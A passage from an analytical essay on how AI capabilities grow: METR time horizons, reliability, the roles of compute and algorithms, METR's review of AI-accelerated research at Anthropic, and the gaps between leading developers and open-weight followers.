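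The public solutions he warned about could affect the trend, since newer models may have seen more of them in training. METR tested this by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to optimise a program. Opus 4.6 also does well at this kind of work elsewhere, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

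The exponential trend also appears outside METR's software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted other benchmarks into time horizons. In science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to more than 3 hours and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though results in all the fields it studied are fairly easy to score.

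Time horizons are harder to measure for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, so it is harder for companies to improve models at tasks such as choosing a research direction. The time horizon may therefore be rising fastest for the work that is easiest to measure.

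Very long time horizons are also hard to interpret, because METR's older tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve colleagues and managers. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. Extrapolating the curve cannot settle this without tests on tasks of that kind.

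### Low reliability

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this his main objection when METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he wrote that models would have plenty of room left to improve on the same tasks if METR demanded 80% or 95% success, and that nobody had data showing how fast the most reliable performance was growing. In an earlier article, *The latest AI scaling graph*, he had written that the time a person needs to solve a problem is a flawed measure of its difficulty.

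The objection clearly affects the level of the curve, but its effect on the growth rate is less certain. If the 80% horizon is always a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Opus 4.6, both grow at the same exponential rate, and the 80% horizon reaches any given length 3.3 doublings later. At 131 days per doubling, that is a delay of 14 months. METR reports that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

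For 99% reliability, the delay could be much longer. Under Ord's half-life model, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts it about six doublings, or a little over two years, behind. Under METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, it is about 2,000 times shorter, which puts it eleven doublings, or four years, behind. On that curve, a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 20 seconds. Neither estimate comes from direct measurement. METR explains that measuring the 99% horizon directly would require many short tasks with almost no faults, because if even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% and every model's horizon would appear to be zero.

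How much reliability matters depends on the use. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful to a programmer who can check its work quickly, but useless to a company that sends the output straight to customers. People also fail at times, but METR's timings leave out their failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

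Companies' records of their own work allow a more direct test. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared such records from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The 80% horizons he inferred from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

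Some of this gap depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's staff worked ten times faster on their own code than the outsiders METR hires. If a company's employees have the same advantage on their own projects, a task that takes them ten minutes can count as more than an hour and a half on METR's scale. That could explain a factor of ten. The remaining factor of three or four is plausible if real work is messier than the benchmark.

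Naam's more important claim is that the horizon in real work is also growing more slowly. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support this claim for the horizon at 80% success, but not at 50%. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own in March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table come from applying METR's formula to those success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks.

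| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four hours. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat faster than METR's original trend. But the implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about a year and a half. Agents had become much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable on short ones.

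The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table, though the October figure agrees with Naam's. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers gave their agents harder work as the agents improved, the averages would understate that improvement.

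The two growth rates lead to very different forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the 80% horizon in real work doubled every 131 days, it would take less than two years to reach the level that benchmarks implied for late 2026. At the pace the OpenAI figures imply, it would take nearly eight years.

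## How much of the progress comes from computing power

Since 2019, the time horizon of the best models and the compute behind them have both grown exponentially. Over the same years, companies hired more researchers and found better algorithms. The fourth premise of the argument from compute is that these other inputs keep pace with compute. If they produced much of the progress, growth in compute alone may not be enough to sustain it.

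If two quantities both grow exponentially, one is always a power of the other, even if they are unrelated. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so the horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.86. But OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, so the horizon also rose as staff size to the power 2.5. Both relationships give a straight line on logarithmic axes, and neither shows what would happen if compute kept growing while hiring stopped.

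To measure how much computing power contributes to progress, researchers need cases in which only one input changed. They can isolate the effect of compute by training the same kind of model at several sizes, or the effect of algorithms by comparing old and new methods at the same size.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the effects of more compute and better algorithms in one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between an older and a newer model as how many times more compute developers would have needed to match the newer model using the algorithms available when the older one was built, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

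Estimates of how much progress comes from better algorithms are rough. In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI analysed how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a higher but broadly consistent rate from the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

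These rates are based on the assumption that better algorithms multiply efficiency by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this assumption against an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed important innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attributed less than another tenfold gain to innovations they had not tested. They then trained LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and transformers, the type behind today's language models, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Once they allowed for this growth, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

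This makes it hard to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. Suppose two methods start out equally good, but the removable loss falls with an exponent of 0.15 under the old method and 0.18 under the new one. The new method is four times as efficient as the old one with a thousand times more compute, and 16 times as efficient with a million times more. The larger gain needed both the new algorithm and the extra compute, so no single percentage describes how much each contributed. If compute had stayed at its 2012 level, algorithms would also have seemed to improve much more slowly.

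The definition of effective compute is not useful when no amount of compute would have let the old method match the new one. For example, Rosetta could not have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy on any computer, so the gain in effective compute from Rosetta to AlphaFold 2 is infinite.

### An equation for new ideas

Companies also need compute to discover better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas in experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this in a model with two equations. The first is

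Y = F(A·C).

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. F turns effective compute into a time horizon, and in the model it can be any smooth function.

The second equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research produces growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, t is time, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much increasing E speeds up improvement. For example, if λ is 0.5, quadrupling E doubles the speed.

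The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, constant experimental compute would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that β is greater than zero, so with constant experimental compute this percentage shrinks as algorithms get better, and A grows only as a power of time. To make algorithms improve exponentially, companies must increase their experiments exponentially, much as chip makers had to keep increasing their research effort to sustain Moore's law.

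Because compute is growing so fast, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) settles within months at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute (E). An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95, which means that ten times the experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient.

If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research compute, the two equations combine into

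growth rate of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·(growth rate of research compute).

γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β stands for the indirect effect through better algorithms. Since the time horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If the growth rate of research compute falls by half, the growth rate of the time horizon therefore does too.

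In this model, compute is ultimately responsible for all of the progress, including the part counted as algorithmic progress in effective compute. But this conclusion depends on leaving researchers out of the second equation. The historical trends alone cannot establish it, because they cannot separate the effects of compute and staff.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The claim that γ is constant is easier to test. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because the developers used nearly the same algorithms for every model in a family. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also used METR's tasks directly, but less carefully than METR normally does.

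If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. The fit used 30 data points, one common slope, and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The common slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906) over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

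However, the largest models had shorter horizons than the line predicts. This may be because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with relatively little text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss if divided optimally between parameters and text. This raised the R² to 0.949. A curve whose slope declines as compute grows fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972, so returns may be diminishing faster than a power law predicts.

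They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two model families. Both families also date from 2024, and their models did not do the long reasoning that later raised time horizons.

In the adjusted data, γ is about 0.45. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. Comparing the two historical trends gives an elasticity of 0.86, about twice as high, because that figure also includes the effect of better algorithms.

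Whitfill and colleagues estimate from this value that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute would grow about 14-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for a little over half of that growth. But the 95% confidence interval for algorithmic improvement runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the share from algorithms could be anywhere between a third and almost three quarters.

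### If compute grows more slowly

The model also predicts how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute up to 2030 and assumed the price of compute would keep falling at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. The table compares the model's predicted time horizons with an extrapolation of the old seven-month doubling time.

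| Length of task | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One week, if γ also declines | 50% | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates because models reach those milestones later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth.

All of these forecasts assume that researchers' labour does not limit the discovery of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix by replacing E with a combination of experimental compute and staff, weighting staff at about two thirds. If OpenAI keeps increasing its staff 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

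That change is small only if research labour grows no faster than the number of human employees. If AI assistants made the effective amount of labour grow tenfold a year, then under the same equation the time horizon would grow about one and a half times as fast, with no change in the growth of compute. Progress in the model would then depend less on compute, and a slowdown in compute would cause shorter delays.

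Since 2025, progress has been faster than the earlier seven-month doubling trend. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 to a 40-hour working week in early 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached that length in late 2026. The doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. If the horizon's growth rate were strictly proportional to that of compute, growth in research compute would have had to rise from fourfold to about 15-fold a year. Public data on chips and spending show no increase close to that size.

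### The speed-up with reasoning models

Progress sped up for the first time in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster that April, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight types of curve to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier AI models only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This method guards against choosing a flexible curve that describes the past well but forecasts badly.

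Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a combined score for mathematics. On these, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so the study cannot give a precise growth rate.

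The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could miss a moderate change. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily. Epoch AI therefore warns that other kinds of work may not have improved as quickly.

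Reasoning models used a new method, but they also used more compute. Developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models write much longer answers at about the same time, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Total training compute need not have grown faster, because reinforcement learning started as a very small share of it and could grow much more quickly than the total.

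*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, argues that this faster growth explains the shorter doubling times. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the compute budget. Ord had reached a similar conclusion about the early gains from reinforcement learning, which took little compute. By November 2026 the slowdown had not happened.

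It is also unclear how much compute contributed to Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually large advance in the spring of 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated its time horizon at 87 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6. METR measured about 16 hours, the most its tests could measure reliably. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd noted that the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. He thought the larger size was a plausible cause of the jump, and doubted that AI had yet made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

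A larger model can cause a single jump in capability. A one-time fivefold increase in training compute would double the time horizon, based on Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity, and growth would then return to its earlier pace. Distinguishing a single jump from lasting acceleration requires results from later models, most of which Anthropic had not released.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

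METR obtained those results later in the year, when its staff examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

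The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall judgement is that the models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

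METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have added as much progress each year as before, while something else added more.

METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that this use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

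In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. The employees answered quickly, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. We would expect a large gap between the 12-fold gain for individuals and the twofold gain for the company if experiments or other slow steps still limit research.

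### How far the estimate can be trusted

The result depends on the choice of models and methods. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

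The index also covers tasks that computers can check easily, so it may overstate progress in other work. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But its comparison period begins in March 2024, just before the acceleration that Epoch AI found, so reasoning models already contributed to progress during most of that period.

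In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had completed three of them between July and October. Including such models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9, where 1.7 was the figure Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

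Outsiders cannot check this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. The redactions matter particularly for the fourth premise. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. METR changed its view of the possible limits several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its assessment.

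METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration already under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

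On the day METR published its findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

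### What the acceleration implies for compute's share

If METR's estimate is right, compute now accounts for a smaller part of Anthropic's progress than it used to. A rough calculation assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year, that algorithms originally improved 3.5-fold a year, and that scores on the index rise with the logarithm of effective compute. At those original rates, compute accounted for a little over half of the progress. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate requires effective compute to grow about 150-fold a year instead of 14-fold. If training compute still grows fourfold, its share of the progress falls to about 28%, or to between 19% and 35% across METR's confidence interval.

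This calculation counts only training compute. Anthropic's AI assistants also run on chips, and they do work that only employees could do before. In the ideas equation that work counts as labour, but the company can get more of it by buying more compute. Whitfill and colleagues excluded all inference compute from their totals, including the kind the assistants use, and METR's finding about training compute does not cover it either. Compute's full contribution may therefore be larger than 28%, but measuring it would require knowing how much compute the assistants use and how much research they produce with it.

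## Whether the differences between generations grow

The claim that exponential growth in compute widens the gaps between machines covers both the gap between successive generations, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the gap between leaders and followers at the same moment. Even if Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, the gap between generations won't necessarily grow, because it also depends on how often the company releases a new model.

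### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) each took about 70 times the training compute of the model before. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 (2025) took only about three times as much as GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, some 15 times what Epoch estimates it took.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
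|---|---|---|---|
| Months between releases | 15 | 34 | 29 |
| Training compute | 70-fold | 70-fold | 3-fold |
| Fall in predicted loss | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gain on the MMLU exam | 12 points | 42 points | At most 14 points |
| Gain on the ECI, in its original units | No estimate | 0.6 | 1 |
| Time horizon, as a ratio | 4.5-fold | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Time horizon, as a difference | 7 seconds | 5 minutes | 2.2 hours |

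Whether the differences grow depends on the measure. For models that use their compute optimally, the loss predicted by the corrected scaling law falls by less with each generation. MMLU scores went from 32% to 44% to 86%, so the second step looks much larger than the first, and the third has to look small because only 14 points remained. Epoch AI avoided this ceiling by judging each step on tests that were prominent at the time and that the older model had found hard. It found large gains at both steps, but it used different tests for each, so its results cannot show which step was larger.

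Of these measures, only the time horizon has no ceiling and covers all four models. GPT-5 lengthened it by a smaller factor than GPT-4 did, but by far more minutes. Although the steps took different amounts of time, the horizon grew at nearly the same pace throughout, doubling about every 7 months in the first step, every 6.5 in the second and every 6 in the third. Compute, however, rose 70-fold in each of the first two steps and only threefold in the last. If the horizon were a power of training compute, the exponent would have to rise from about 0.35 in the first step to 0.85 in the second and 2.8 in the third.

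### Steps on the capabilities index

Epoch AI's table of models allows more comparisons because it lists both Epoch Capabilities Index scores and training compute estimates for several pairs of successive models. The gains below are in points on the published index.

| Step | Years | Training compute | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 2023–2024 | 9.8-fold | 9.5 |
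| Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 4.8-fold | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2023–2025 | 18-fold | 11.8 |
| Grok-2 to Grok 3 (xAI) | 2024–2025 | 12-fold | 8.3 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 1.4-fold | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 83% less | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2025–2026 | 1.9-fold | 7.6 |

In the first four steps, each tenfold increase in compute came with 8 to 10 more points, which is the pattern of logarithmic returns. Compute alone probably added fewer points, because the newer models also had better algorithms and data. The scores are uncertain by several points.

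The last three steps brought similar gains for much less additional compute, because developers had begun to train their models to reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this training lets developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $2 million of reasoning training and $20 million of pretraining matches one with $200 million of pretraining. OpenAI did not apply the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, probably because it lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Some of the largest recent steps between generations therefore came from a change of method, so their size is weak evidence of the returns to compute.

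Gains in the best score on the index may have grown in 2026. The best score was 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 159 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The best score rose by 9 points in eight and a half months, then by 15 in six and a half. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds new results, which could account for part of the difference. If the difference is real, progress sped up on a scale where steady exponential growth in task length would appear as a straight line.

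### A follower three months behind

If one company reaches every level of capability L months after the leader, and the leader's time horizon doubles every T months, the leader's horizon is always 2^(L/T) times the follower's. With a lag of three months and a doubling time of seven months, the ratio is 1.35. The table also shows the gap on an index that rises by 14 points a year.

| Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Difference | Ratio | Gap on the index |
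|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.35 | 3.5 points |
| 4 hours | 2 hours 58 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes | 1.35 | 3.5 points |
| 16 hours | 11 hours 53 minutes | 4 hours 7 minutes | 1.35 | 3.5 points |

The difference grows 16-fold in the 28 months the leader takes to get from the first row of the table to the last, while the ratio, the gap on the index and the lag stay the same. It can therefore be correct to say either that the leader is pulling away or that nothing has changed, depending on the measure.

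The ratio does change if progress speeds up. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR's latest results imply, the same three-month lag makes the leader's horizon 1.8 times the follower's. In cybersecurity, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that time horizons for hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Open models were also 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which could therefore handle tasks twice as long. But GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the testers let it use five times as many tokens. If an open model gained as much from extra tokens, a follower using more of them per task could overtake a leader using fewer.

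The value of a lead of constant length depends on what only the leader can do while it lasts. The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and costs fall sharply once an open model can do the same work. On this account, customers keep paying for the lead even though it never lengthens.

### "Meek Models"

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap should eventually close. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on training every year. Both begin with that budget, which buys about 10^20 FLOP, and both follow the same scaling law,

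L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155).

Each year, better hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute by 2.8. The meek developer's spending stays fixed, so its effective compute grows about fourfold a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

At first the leader's extra compute opens a gap in loss. Later the leader has little removable loss left, while the meek model is still improving, so the gap narrows. It is widest after

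ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155·ln 3.57),

or about 3.3 years. If the meek developer has the budget of GPT-2, which cost $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid-2020s. With Kaplan's exponent of about 0.057 the wait is nearly three times as long.

The next table works out what these assumptions imply for loss and for two other measures of the gap.

| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Meek model's removable loss, as a multiple of the leader's | Meek model's lag |
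|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7.2 | 4.8 years |

The gap in loss between the two models halves between the fourth year and the tenth, but the meek model trails the leader by more and more time, and the ratio of their removable losses grows exponentially, by 22% a year. If errors on each step of a task fell in proportion to removable loss, the leader could complete tasks seven times as long as the meek model could after ten years. The same equations therefore show the models converging when compared by the difference in their losses and diverging on other measures.

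Gundlach and colleagues defend loss as a measure in several ways. Loss fell from 5.16 for GPT-2 to 4.36 for GPT-3 on the same text, and it has tracked progress in AI over the years. They also convert loss into MMLU scores with an S-shaped curve and get the same rise and fall in the gap, although the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. Finally, they argue that the two models become harder to tell apart. An ideal observer who knows how each model predicts text needs about 2.65/ΔL tokens to tell, with 95% confidence, which one predicts better, where ΔL is the gap in loss. That comes to 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years, which is still only a sentence or two.

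The result depends most on the assumption that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. If the leader kept its algorithms secret and the meek developer gained only from cheaper hardware, the gap in loss after ten years would be about 0.49 instead of 0.09. With no shared progress, the gap would never narrow, because diminishing returns let a follower catch up only if the follower also keeps improving.

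The gap in capability closes faster for people who only run models than for those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year until they can afford the largest one available. Their data fit this prediction better than the one about training. By 2025, the gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best model and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had shrunk considerably. When they compared training budgets, they had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, and the gap looked constant or growing.

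They also limit their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data the models generate themselves, which is how developers have made much of their progress since 2024. They accept that in contests, a rival with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling ahead, at least until play is nearly perfect.

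### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a partial test. Their developers usually have less compute than the leading closed companies, though far more than $1,000 worth. In one respect the results favour these developers, who can evidently come close to a leader's recent level with a small fraction of the compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 had scored 147 half a year earlier with 86 times as much compute, and GPT-5 had scored 150 with 11 times as much.

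The leading closed models have meanwhile improved too, and open models still lag behind them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the other 29 days had passed since then. Earlier open models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, in 2025) behind at release.

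Epoch AI's figures don't show the gap closing either. Between 2023 and October 2025, open models were on average three months and about 7 index points behind closed ones. In the first five months of 2026, they were on average four months and 8 points behind, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, so the gap may have grown slightly or not at all. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If it required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months.

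Other measurements give longer lags, especially where developers cannot prepare for the test. *How far behind are open models?* found lags of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a comparison of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in October 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The 4-month figure came from 70 separate tasks and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The longer lag on simulated attacks would fit the idea that small differences matter more in long tasks, but the institute ran few simulations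 and considers them weaker evidence.

All these estimates may understate the lag, because companies hold back some of their best models. Researchers also disagree about how the lag has changed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at its widest, nearly ten months, in December 2024, whereas *How far behind are open models?* puts it at its narrowest a month later. None of the estimates shows the steadily lengthening lag that *Meek Models* implies for a developer on a constant budget, presumably because open-weight developers have raised their budgets too. If the lag stays at a few months, the gap in capability stays roughly constant on the index but grows in hours, as in the worked example.

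The leading companies have not pulled away from each other either. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

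### When a small advantage decides the outcome

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a small gap in ability can have very large consequences. A runner wins a race by a fraction of a second, an investor with an edge of 1% a year ends up with a fortune, and a delivery company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a lot by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes. Branwen is answering people who argue that AI will change little because hard problems give diminishing returns to computing power. He adds that the gap may not be small, since faster code, specialised chips and more hardware might let the best machine solve problems twice or ten times as large as its rivals can.

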